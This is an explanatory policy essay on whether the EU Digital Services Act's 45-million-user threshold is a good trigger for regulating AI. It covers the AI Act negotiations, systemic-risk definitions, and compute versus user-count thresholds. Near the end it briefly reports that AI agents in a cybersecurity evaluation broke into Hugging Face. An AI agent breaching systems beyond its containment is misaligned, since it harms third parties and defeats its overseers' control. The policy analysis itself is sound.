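# Whether the Digital Services Act's 45-million-user rule is a good model for AI

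## What the 45-million-user rule does

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's regulation on online intermediaries, places its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In October 2023, the same figure appeared as a proposed threshold for general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots, in a paper of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate. The question is whether the number of users is a good way to decide which AI should face the strictest rules.

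The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to intermediary services, which transmit or store information that other people supply. These range from internet access providers and web hosts to social networks and online marketplaces. Every provider has some duties, online platforms have more, and the full set applies to services that the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated as very large online platforms (VLOPs) or very large online search engines (VLOSEs). National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators supervise most providers, but only the Commission can enforce the special duties of VLOPs and VLOSEs.

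### Which services can fall under the rule

User numbers matter only for a service that Article 3 defines as an online platform or an online search engine. An online platform is a hosting service that stores information at a user's request and disseminates it to the public. "The public" means a potentially unlimited number of people, so a post in a group whose administrator decides who may join is not public. A service is not an online platform if public posting is only a minor and ancillary feature, as with the comments section of an online newspaper. An online search engine lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and returns results in any format.

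These definitions can cover one part of a product and leave out another. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the audience for its channels, a feature for broadcasting posts to followers. Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, PYMNTS reported. That figure excludes people who used WhatsApp only for private messages. Reddit and Roblox joined the tier in August 2026 as platforms because their users can disseminate third-party content to the public, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026). ChatGPT joined on the same day as a search engine because it can answer queries by searching the web. Neither definition mentions AI, and a trained model that nobody has built into a service meets neither.

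### Article 33, step by step

At least once every six months, each platform and search engine must publish its average number of monthly active recipients in the EU over the previous six months. An active recipient of a platform is anyone who has asked it to host something or has seen or heard information on it. This includes visitors without accounts, but not registered users who stay away. For a search engine, the person must have entered a query and seen results. Where possible, providers should avoid counting someone twice for using both the website and the app, and they may leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. Regulators may ask at any time for an updated figure and an explanation of how the provider calculated it. The Commission may also prescribe a counting method, although Brandstätter and Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation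 of tech company user numbers* that it had given this task lower priority.

The threshold is 45 million users, or about 10% of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it whenever the population has risen or fallen by at least 5% since 2020, or since the last adjustment. The new threshold must equal 10% of the population, rounded to a whole number of millions. For example, if the population grew by 5%, from 450 million to 472.5 million, the threshold would rise to 47 million. Article 33 does not allow the Commission to change the number for other reasons, such as a smaller service turning out to be dangerous. The legislators wanted an early review of the number, and the European Commission (2025) carried it out. It concluded that the threshold remained fit for purpose, according to the summary in the European Outdoor Group's *Commission evaluates the Digital Services Act’s interaction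 with other EU laws*.

A service that passes 45 million users takes on the extra duties only after the Commission adopts a decision naming it. The Commission may rely on the provider's published figure, on data it has requested, or on any other information available to it. If it uses information other than the published figure, it must give the provider 10 working days to comment. It may also designate a service whose provider supplies no numbers. For Pornhub, the Commission's list of designated services shows only "above 45" million, with a note that the Commission determined this itself. The Commission has much less freedom to decline to designate a service. It "shall" designate any service that reaches the threshold, and Article 33 does not require it to examine first whether the service is harmful.

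The duties take effect four months after the Commission notifies the provider. ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox, for example, have until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* of 31 August 2026.

If a service stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year, the Commission must end its designation, and the special duties lapse four months later. Stripchat, a pornographic streaming site, is the only service to have left the tier this way so far. It entered in December 2023, and the Commission terminated its designation in May 2025. The Commission opened proceedings against the site that same day and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

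As of 6 November 2026, the Commission's list contained 28 designated services: 25 platforms and three search engines (Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT). The Commission announced the first 19 in April 2023 (*Commission designates first set of Very Large Online Platforms and Search Engines*, 2023). The tier now includes social networks, shops, app stores, pornographic sites, a games platform and an encyclopaedia. Reported audiences range from 45 million for the pornographic site XNXX to 416.6 million for YouTube, but both services are in the same tier.

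### Why the legislators chose size

The reasons for the rule are in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law. In recital 75, the European Parliament and Council cited the role that very large platforms play, because of their reach, in public debate, trade and how people obtain information, and the critical role of search engines in making information findable. According to recital 76, very large services may cause societal risks that differ "in scope and impact" from those of smaller platforms, and once a service reaches a significant share of the population, its systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact in the Union. The legislators concluded that such services should carry the highest standard of care.

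This reasoning has two parts. First, the same flaw harms more people on a larger service. If a badly designed recommender system, the software that chooses what a user sees next, harms one user in a thousand, it harms 1,000 people on a service with one million users and 45,000 on a service with 45 million. Second, other harms hardly arise at all on a small service. A platform that reaches a few thousand voters is unlikely to distort a national election, whatever its design. The recital calls the 45-million figure an "operational threshold", which seems the right description, because it is a workable place to draw a line but neither point implies that the danger begins there.

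Before the law was final, the Brussels think tank CERRE questioned the proposal's reliance on size. Its issue paper *What is the harm in size* (2021) observed that the proposal started from the premise that a service's size is related to its potential for harm, and asked whether regulators might need to consider factors besides reach.

Amazon later went to court to annul the designation of its Amazon Store, arguing that the rule infringed, among other rights, its freedom to conduct a business and equality before the law. The General Court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025 (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23*, 2025). According to heise's *Court backs EU*, the judges found no mistake in the assumption that very large platforms can pose risks to society. Irene Kamara of Tilburg Law School told Courthouse News that the court's understanding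 of systemic risk focuses on who may be harmed and does not require platforms to be part of a "system".

According to Global Freedom of Expression (2026), a case-law project at Columbia University, the law regards a service that meets the threshold as posing systemic risks. This is close to a presumption. A provider can dispute its user count or the classification of its service, but Article 33 contains no procedure for avoiding designation by proving that the service is safe.

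### What designation triggers

Risk assessment comes after designation. Under Article 34, the provider must identify and analyse the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The DSA has no one-sentence definition of systemic risk and instead lists four categories:

- the dissemination of illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material, illegal hate speech or offers of counterfeit goods;
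- negative effects on fundamental rights, including privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, the protection of minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

The provider must consider how severe and how probable each of these risks is, and how its recommender systems, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data practices influence it. It must complete the first assessment by the day the duties start to apply and repeat it at least once a year. It must also assess the risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them. The law firm Slaughter and May expects this last requirement to burden AI providers in particular, because their models and features change quickly.

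The other main duties are as follows.

| DSA article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 35 | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks, for example by redesigning features, testing algorithms, speeding up moderation or labelling deepfakes |
| 37 | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year and, if the result is not fully positive, respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month |
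| 38 | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling the user |
| 39 | Keep a public, searchable repository of advertisements, showing who paid for each one, whom it targeted and how many people it reached |
| 40 | Give regulators the data they need to check compliance, and give vetted researchers data for the study of systemic risks |
| 41 | Maintain a compliance team that is independent of the company's operations |
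| 42 | Publish the results of the risk assessment and the audit |
| 43 | Pay an annual supervisory fee in proportion to its number of users, up to 0.05% of worldwide net income |

The Commission can demand information, inspect premises, and order a provider to give access to its databases and algorithms. It can fine a provider up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for breaching the DSA, and up to 1% for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests. By November 2026 the Commission had fined three companies in the tier: X (€120 million, in December 2025), Temu (€200 million, in May 2026) and AliExpress (€550 million, in July 2026).

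The user count plays a fairly modest role in the DSA. It determines who must look for systemic risks and submit to outside scrutiny. The later assessments, audits and Commission investigations are meant to establish how serious those risks are.

### Two kinds of trigger for AI

Applying such a rule to AI requires a few more terms. A general-purpose AI model is a trained model that can do many tasks and that developers can build into many products. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on such a model. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on GPT models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

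A trigger is the measurable fact that brings extra duties into force. The DSA's trigger depends on how many people use a service, so it applies only after people have started using the service, and the figure can change from month to month. A trigger based on training compute depends on how a developer made a model. The developer can estimate the compute before anyone outside the company has used the model, and the figure stays the same however many people use it later. A model also doesn't correspond to a single service, since one model may power dozens of products and a single product may switch models. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, uses training compute as its main trigger and reach as a secondary criterion. Its definition of "systemic risk" also differs from the DSA's four categories.

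Anyone who wants to copy the 45-million-user rule for AI must accept two premises. The first is that services with more users pose more risk. This is somewhat plausible for platforms, because much of the harm the DSA addresses occurs when content reaches people, and a larger audience means more exposure. For AI, widely used systems would have to be more dangerous often enough for a user count to select roughly the right ones.

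The other premise is that regulators can count users early enough to act. The DSA uses a six-month average and then allows four months for compliance. That timetable is tolerable when harm builds up gradually on a service that already has many users. An AI rule with the same timetable would protect people only from harms that occur after a system has gained many users and the Commission has obtained a usable count of them.

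## How the number entered the AI Act talks and why it dropped out

A Council paper of 17 October 2023 included a proposal to apply a 45-million-user threshold to AI, but the draft of 28 November, six weeks later, left it out. The final AI Act brought back the number of end users, but only as one of several criteria and without a figure.

### Tiers before the figure

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended use. That works for a product with one purpose, but not for general-purpose AI models, which the negotiators often called foundation models. The think tank Bruegel made this criticism during the talks, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, and suggested borrowing from the DSA so that only "systemically important" foundation models would carry the full set of obligations. It argued that the firms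 behind such models can better afford to comply, and that a mistake by a small firm with few customers does less damage. The first argument concerns cost and has no bearing on risk, while the second is the DSA's own argument about scale.

The EU institutions took up the idea at the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, a negotiating meeting between the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The Commission orally proposed a two-tier compromise there, according to Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Bloomberg then reported, in an article that Gulf News republished, that negotiators had backed additional constraints on the biggest AI systems, and described this as a tiered approach similar to the DSA's. No written draft existed yet, and Bloomberg mentioned no user figure, so its comparison covered the DSA's tiers but not its threshold.

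### The October proposal

The figure came from Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency and negotiated for the member states. It appears in note 13921/23, formally titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). The Presidency outlined possible "landing zones" for a deal, without draft legal text, and asked the other governments for early feedback before the trilogue of 24 October.

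It proposed basic transparency duties for all foundation models and two stricter tiers, one of them for "very capable" foundation models. Before releasing such a model, the provider would have to arrange regular red-teaming, in which outside testers look for vulnerabilities, and set up a system for assessing and mitigating risks. After release, independent auditors or researchers would check compliance.

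The Presidency suggested training compute as the trigger for this tier because nobody yet had the tools to predict or measure what such models could do. It proposed that the threshold match the compute expected for the best-performing models of 2024 and 2025, but gave no number. A provider whose model exceeded the threshold could try to show that the model was not very capable. The AI Office, an EU body that the Presidency wanted to create, could include a model below the threshold in exceptional cases.

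The other strict tier was for general-purpose AI systems "at scale". The Presidency justified it in one sentence, saying that wide adoption may bring higher risks. A system would qualify with "[10 000]" registered business users, meaning developers, or "[45 million]" registered end users. The square brackets marked the numbers as provisional, and the Presidency did not explain how it had chosen them. Providers in this tier would also have to arrange external red-teaming and to assess and mitigate risks. A popular chatbot built on a fairly modest model could therefore face much the same duties as a frontier model.

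The proposal was more flexible than Article 33 of the DSA. A provider could request an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the specific risks associated with wide adoption. The Presidency also suggested that the duties might extend to smaller systems that posed risks providers could not adequately address in the underlying model. The user count was in effect a default that evidence could override in either direction, which seems a better design for a technology whose risks were still poorly understood.

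The Presidency's proposal also differed from the DSA in counting registered users rather than active ones. A chatbot could have 45 million registered users but far fewer active ones, or more active users than registered ones if people could use it without an account.

### Did the figure come from the DSA?

The Presidency may have taken the 45 million figure from the DSA, which uses the same threshold, but it gave no source when it explained the at-scale tier. It cited the DSA for a different idea, a register of vetted red-testers modelled on the DSA's "trusted flaggers". These are organisations whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms.

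The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's 2022 law on the market power of large technology companies, is a closer match. One of its tests for identifying a "gatekeeper" is whether a service has at least 45 million monthly active end users and at least 10,000 yearly active business users in the EU. The Presidency put the same two numbers in brackets, whereas the DSA has no threshold for business users. The main difference is that the DMA requires a service to reach both numbers, while the Presidency would have accepted either. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, also cited the DMA at the time, in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, when it recommended thresholds for compute, end users and business users.

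The DSA uses the 45 million figure to indicate how many people a harmful service could affect, while the DMA uses it to help show that businesses depend on a platform to reach their customers. If the Presidency did copy the pair from the DMA, the figure of 10,000 business users still in the AI Act began as a measure of market power rather than danger.

### Who objected, and to what

Reuters reported the 45-million figure shortly before the trilogue of 24 October, in a story that BusinessWorld published as *EU lawmakers struggle to reach agreement on AI rules*. It said unnamed opponents thought smaller platforms could be just as risky. In *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023), Google asked the negotiators to reject the at-scale tier outright.

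Other critics were more worried about compute. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), a joint statement with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two other companies, described all three of the Presidency's tiers. It objected that specific metrics would need constant updating and would be easy to circumvent. Its detailed objections were to FLOP, which it said had no correlation with a model's capabilities, and it made no separate case against the user threshold. Negotiators nevertheless kept compute and dropped the 45-million figure, so the public objections explain little about the outcome.

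France, Germany and Italy, the most powerful opponents, objected to tiers of any kind. Agreement on a tiered approach had seemed likely after the October trilogue, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), but the three countries then opposed it. In November they circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), which proposed that developers of foundation models follow a code of conduct, with no sanctions at first.

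They had two main arguments. One was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself", as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* quoted them. This objection is stronger against a compute threshold than against one based on users, because a chatbot with 45 million users is an application in use.

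Their other argument does count against a user threshold. According to Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), the three governments thought that rules binding only the major providers, most of them American, would give smaller European firms only an apparent advantage. Customers might trust those firms less and go elsewhere, so the governments wanted the same rules to bind everyone. This argument is about competition, and it could be correct even if large systems were more dangerous than small ones.

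On 1 December 2023, Bommasani and four Stanford colleagues published *Towards Compromise* through the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). They accepted Spain's two-tier structure for models but wanted the upper tier to depend on demonstrated impact on society, which they considered the main reason for a government to scrutinise anything. The law would state this principle and leave the threshold to the AI Office, which could change it quickly. Their list of possible measures included the total number of users across all applications built on a model, but they named no figure. They presented the plan as a political compromise, not as their ideal.

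This proposal was similar to the at-scale tier, since both depended on how widely people actually used the technology. But the Stanford researchers applied the test to a model, adding up its uses across many products, while the Presidency had applied it to one system at a time.

### The November draft

On 19 November the Commission circulated a possible compromise that combined tiers for general-purpose AI with codes of practice. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reported that the Council and Parliament negotiators met again on 27 November and made no progress on foundation models. The next day the Presidency sent the member states note 16097/23, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which has the same formal title as the October paper.

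This time there was draft legal text, and it placed the strictest duties on general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". A model could enter this category in three ways:

- It had high-impact capabilities, which the law would presume if the developer had used more than 10^26 FLOP to train it.
- It had a significant impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the law would presume if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU had access to it.
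- The AI Office decided that its capabilities or impact were equivalent.

A provider whose model met either the compute or the business-user condition would have had two weeks to notify the Commission, and could have argued that the model exceptionally posed no systemic risk. The 45-million figure was gone, along with the at-scale tier for systems. The criteria for an AI Office decision covered the model's size and data, its training cost and its benchmark results, but not its end users.

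The Presidency summarised the two remaining thresholds for the member states but did not explain why it had removed the third. Judging by the text, the most likely reason is that the rules now applied to models instead of systems. Business users, whom the Presidency had equated with developers in October, are customers of a model, while the public mostly uses products built on it. Once the draft no longer had a separate tier for systems, it had no obvious place for a threshold for end users.

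The DSA may also have played a part. The same note contains a draft recital about models embedded in a VLOP or VLOSE. These models would come under the DSA's risk-management rules, and the corresponding AI Act duties would be presumed fulfilled unless significant risks emerged that the DSA did not cover. The Presidency was therefore considering how the two laws overlapped. It may have concluded that the DSA already dealt with services with very large audiences, although it did not link the recital to the missing figure. Pressure from France, Germany and Italy may also have contributed, since fewer triggers meant less regulation, but it does not explain why the Presidency dropped end users and kept business users.

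### What the final Act kept

Negotiators reached a political agreement on 8 December 2023. They lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the November figure, and stopped treating the number of business users as sufficient on its own.

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact it considers equivalent, based on seven criteria in Annex XIII. Two of these concern reach. Point (f) is the model's impact on the internal market, which the law presumes to be high once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Point (g) is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

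| | October 2023 note | November 2023 note | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach rule applies to | Systems | Models | Models |
| Compute | Separate tier for very capable models, no figure yet | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than 10^25 FLOP |
| Business users | [10,000], sufficient alone | 10,000, sufficient alone | 10,000, as part of one criterion |
| End users | [45 million], sufficient alone | Not included | A criterion, no figure |
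| How a provider can object | Request an exemption from the at-scale tier | Argue that the model poses no systemic risk | Argue this when notifying, or request reassessment after designation |

Compute and reach have very different practical effects. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that its model will meet it, but has no such duty when the model reaches 10,000 business users. The law then presumes only that the model meets one of seven criteria, and nothing further happens unless the Commission decides to act.

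The DSA's influence is easier to see in the Act's structure than in its numbers. Cornelia Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, analysed a leaked version of the deal and found that it followed the DSA's tiered approach, with transparency duties for all general-purpose models and more duties for the most capable. She also noted that a company must go to court to challenge its designation under the DSA, while the AI Act lets a provider rebut the classification before the regulator, much as the DMA does for gatekeepers. Kutterer suggested that the negotiators may have allowed this because they knew so little about the systemic risks of highly capable models.

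The Commission may be able to designate a model because of its reach alone, but this is less clear. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it treats high-impact capabilities and a significant market impact due to reach as alternatives. So do some of the people who negotiated the law, whose *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) described designation based on "size, impact and reach" as separate from designation based on capabilities. The signatories included members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act and Carme Artigas, Spain's former minister for digitalisation and AI, according to Computing's *MEPs warn EU against weakening landmark AI rules*.

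The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65), however, covers only risks that are "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. Commenting on the leaked draft, Kutterer asked whether the law would exclude known risks of smaller models even when those risks became systemic. Suppose that 100 million people use a cheap model that is well behind the frontier. The Commission could cite the model's user numbers under Annex XIII, but the provider could reasonably reply, based on the definition's wording, that the model's risks are not specific to high-impact capabilities.

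The Commission has some power to give reach more weight because it can update the criteria in Annex XIII through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. It could therefore attach a figure to the end-user criterion, even 45 million, without reopening the Act. The definition in Article 3(65), which only the legislators can change, would still apply.

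## Whether user numbers track the risk

The first premise of a user threshold for AI is that more users mean more risk. The DSA gives no formula for weighing the size of an audience against the severity of a harm. *Application of the Risk Management Framework to Russian disinformation campaigns*, an August 2023 study for the European Commission, proposed one for deciding when harmful content amounts to a systemic risk under the DSA. The study tracked pro-Kremlin accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, YouTube, TikTok and Telegram during 2022.

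### How severity and audience combine

The researchers' rule was that the more dangerous content is in its context, the smaller the audience at which it becomes a systemic risk. They first judged the danger using five factors adapted from a UN test for incitement to hatred: the context, the speaker's position, the content itself, the audience and the likelihood of harm. They then measured how many people the content reached and how far recommender systems had promoted it. War propaganda from Russian state media counted as a systemic risk because it incited violence during an ongoing war and came from official channels with large audiences.

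This rule is not official policy. The European Commission's *Digital Services Act study* (2023), the web page that accompanied the research, described the research as independent and as one of many sources officials could consider. The researchers also designed the rule for assessing risks on a service, not for choosing which services to regulate. But if they are right, no single number of users can mark where systemic risk begins, because the number depends on the harm.

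The study's data partly support the size rule. Pro-Kremlin accounts had their largest audiences on Meta's platforms, but their audience grew fastest on Telegram, where it more than tripled after the start of the war. Telegram was the only one of the six platforms that the Commission had not designated when it published the study. Trends also differed between large platforms. Between January and May 2023, average engagement with pro-Kremlin accounts rose by 36% on Twitter, after Elon Musk lifted restrictions on them, and fell by 20% on Facebook. A user count would have put both services in the same tier without showing which one was becoming more dangerous.

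Cornelia Kutterer cautioned in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that regulators could not apply the 45-million-user rule directly to AI models, because the public cannot directly access a model's output as it can a post. She still thought the rule indicated how the Commission might assess such models. The difference in access matters because a post's audience is a fair measure of how many people it could harm, whereas a chatbot's answer usually has one reader and may harm that reader, nobody, or thousands of people who have never used the chatbot.

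### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Suppose also that one user in a million wants to use it to cause a disaster, and that one such person is enough.

| Users | Users harmed per year | Chance of at least one malicious user |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 10% |
| 1 million | 10 | 63% |
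| 5 million | 50 | 99.3% |
| 45 million | 450 | Almost 100% |
| 100 million | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

The middle column rises in proportion to the number of users, so a user count is a good guide to this kind of harm. The last column comes from the formula 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N, where N is the number of users. It rises quickly and then flattens out. Going from five million to 45 million users adds less than one percentage point, so this risk has almost stopped growing well before a service reaches the DSA's threshold. To catch the risk early, regulators would need a threshold well below one million users, which would cover a great many harmless services.

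The formula also understates the risk from small services, because it assumes that malicious people choose their tools at random. They are likely to look for one that will help them. If a chatbot with weak safeguards attracts one malicious user in 10,000, 50,000 users are enough to reach the same 99.3% probability.

The table leaves out whether the chatbot can help a malicious user. Such a user gains little from a model that provides no more information than a library book, however many other people use the model. The number of users affects the chance that someone will try to cause a disaster of this kind, but whether they succeed depends partly on the model's capabilities.

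### The case for looking at capability

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, concentrates on risks of this second kind. Developers of models with systemic risk who follow the Code must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; loss of human control over AI; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, describe the July 2025 Code as a compromise that ended up close to traditional AI safety concerns and gave little space to fundamental rights. The Code overlaps most clearly with the DSA's categories on manipulation. In a September 2025 draft of the paper, Hacker and colleagues noted that the DSA also covers CBRN threats as a matter of public security, but for a platform this mostly means stopping people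 from spreading instructions or organising attacks.

User numbers matter more to some of these four risks than to others. One person with a biological weapon could kill many people who have never used the model. User numbers matter more in cyber offence, because each additional attacker can reach additional victims. Manipulation is the closest to the harms of social media, because a model that misleads its users can mislead more people if it has more users. Loss of control may not require any users. The Code's list of characteristics that make a risk more systemic includes both dependence on reach and "asymmetric impact", where a small trigger causes disproportionate damage.

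Google argued in October 2023 that the number of users was a poor and unstable measure of risk. In its view, danger came from a system's harmful capabilities, which existed before anyone used it. Malicious users would seek out a suitable tool even if it was unpopular, while millions of people might use another tool for trivial tasks. Google added that a system with few users could have large consequences if those users made decisions in a critical sector.

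The company had an obvious interest in this conclusion, since the proposed tier for systems "at scale" would have imposed extra duties on the AI products it was building for a mass audience. It also rejected compute thresholds, preferring performance tests with the details left to voluntary codes.

Even so, the argument is correct for the last column of the table. It is much weaker for the middle column, as Google partly conceded when it wrote that capabilities drive risk, "not scale alone", and that known harms might become more likely as more people used a system.

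### What a capability test can miss

The AI Act covers only risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It may therefore exclude many everyday harms that do not require an advanced model. Hacker and colleagues compared three readings of "specific" and concluded that the one likely to prevail requires a risk to be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others. Under that reading, even a serious danger would not count if it were equally high in old and new models.

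Hacker and colleagues' clearest example is hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Hallucination rates generally fall as models improve. Chelli and colleagues (2024), whom they cite, measured 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for GPT-4. But if a developer halved the rate while its audience tripled, the total number of false answers would rise by half. Hacker and colleagues saw only a narrow way to bring hallucinations under the Act's definition, by arguing that advanced models make more convincing mistakes. The DSA covers false claims about elections or individuals more easily, but only when a designated platform or search engine builds generative AI into its service.

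Mass discrimination, which the DSA names, is a less clear case. Hacker and colleagues concluded that it also counts as a systemic risk under the AI Act, although the evidence is mixed on whether more advanced models are more biased. One of their reasons was that people use the most advanced models in more settings, so the same bias does more damage. Their case for including discrimination in a capability test therefore depends partly on reach.

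Hacker and colleagues judged that the DSA identifies systemic risk better than the AI Act does, because it covers a broader list of harms and avoids what they call the "moving target problem". Under the AI Act, a model could lose its systemic-risk status because a competitor released a better one, even though its own flaws and users had not changed. A platform leaves the DSA's top tier when its audience shrinks, and they observed in their draft that the risk typically shrinks as well.

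This argument supports a broad definition of risk more than a threshold of 45 million. Hacker and colleagues accept that a law may use thresholds for practical reasons, such as sparing small companies or giving everyone a clear line, as long as it does not imply that everything below the line is safe. In one of their examples, people use image models well behind the frontier to make fake nude pictures of others. An app for this purpose can do serious harm without much compute or a large audience, so it would be hard to catch with a threshold for either one.

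### Amazon's challenge

Amazon's lawsuit over its designation also disputed the link between size and risk. The company argued that its store creates no systemic risks because it sells goods and does not spread or amplify opinions. It said the DSA's regime was meant for services that depend on advertising and spreading content, according to eucrim's *Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights*. Amazon lost its case two months after the fashion retailer Zalando lost a similar challenge.

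The General Court held that distinguishing between platforms by their number of users was "neither arbitrary nor manifestly inappropriate", because a platform with more than 45 million users may expose a large number of people to illegal content. According to the press release of the Court of Justice of the European Union, this applied to marketplaces too. The General Court thus rejected Amazon's position, which implied that a large audience is a warning sign only on certain kinds of service.

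The judges gave the legislature broad discretion and asked only whether it had made a manifest error. Their ruling therefore establishes that size is a lawful criterion, but not that it is an accurate one. They also based their reasoning on the number of people exposed, so it would apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice to millions of people, but not to a model that helps one person build a weapon.

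Amazon appealed the ruling, as Tar reported in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (February 2026). The Commission also appealed, although it had won. It argued that the judges should not have let Amazon use the case to challenge the legality of certain DSA provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (May 2026).

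### Four test cases

The two triggers give different results for four kinds of AI. The user numbers in the table are again invented, and the 45-million rule is assumed to cover every kind of AI system.

| System | Caught by 45 million users? | Caught by training compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with 60 million EU users | Yes | If it runs on a frontier model |
| Small model that helps run a power grid | No | No |
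| Companion app with 5 million EU users | No | Only the underlying model, if it is large enough |
| Frontier model with no public users | No | Yes, unless the research exemption applies |

The mass-market chatbot is the best case for a user threshold. Bad advice, bias and harm to children all increase with its audience, even if its model was trained with too little compute to meet a compute threshold. If it runs on a frontier model, both thresholds apply, and each directs regulators to problems they might miss if they used only the other.

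The power-grid model might have a few dozen users, yet a failure could leave a city without electricity. Hacker and colleagues warn that a compute threshold can miss small systems embedded in critical infrastructure, and Google cited critical sectors in arguing against counting users. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses suits this case better because it includes AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, whatever the model's size or number of users.

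A service with fewer users can do more harm. Suppose the design of a companion app, which simulates a friend or partner, makes serious harm 100 times as likely as in the worked example, so that it affects one user in 1,000 each year. With five million users, the app would harm 5,000 people a year, five times as many as the chatbot with 100 million users. The rate could be higher because people may talk to a companion for hours a day, yet in a monthly user count each of them counts the same as someone who asks a chatbot for one recipe. The DSA recognises this sort of harm, since its recitals mention behavioural addiction, but the app has too few users to be designated. Because its conversations are private, it may not be an "online platform" at all.

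A user threshold cannot measure the risk from a model with no public users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as the independent evaluator METR described in an investigation published that August. The harm depended on what the agents could do and how well OpenAI contained them, not on the size of the company's public audience.

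A compute threshold can identify such a model, but the duties it triggers may not apply during testing. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that some lawyers thought the AI Act's research exemption covered such tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Read literally, this could exclude an unreleased model, however dangerous, though not one the company already sold. But a provider's duty to notify the Commission about a model's compute can arise before release, and the Code of Practice calls for safety measures throughout a model's life. Both suggest that oversight was meant to begin earlier than the literal reading allows.

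### Laws outside the EU

California uses user numbers and training compute as triggers for different purposes. Its AI Transparency Act (SB 942), signed in 2024, applies to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Their providers must offer a free tool for detecting AI-generated content and include disclosures in what their systems produce. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed a year later, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

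South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, follows this division only in part. It ties safety duties for the most powerful systems to training compute, but its labelling duties do not depend on the number of users. The Act's implementing rules use daily user numbers as one way to decide which foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country.

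## Whether AI users can be counted, and in time

The second premise is that regulators can count users early enough to act. The only practical test so far is ChatGPT, the first generative AI service in the DSA's top tier.

### From the first report to the duties

In October 2025 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU over the previous six months (Jahangir, *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?*, 2025). That was 2.7 times the threshold. The average rose to about 159.1 million for the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU* (2026). The European Commission designated the service on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

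The Commission took about ten months to act on the first figure, and the duties begin about 14 months after that figure. The figure was itself an average over a period that began in spring 2025.

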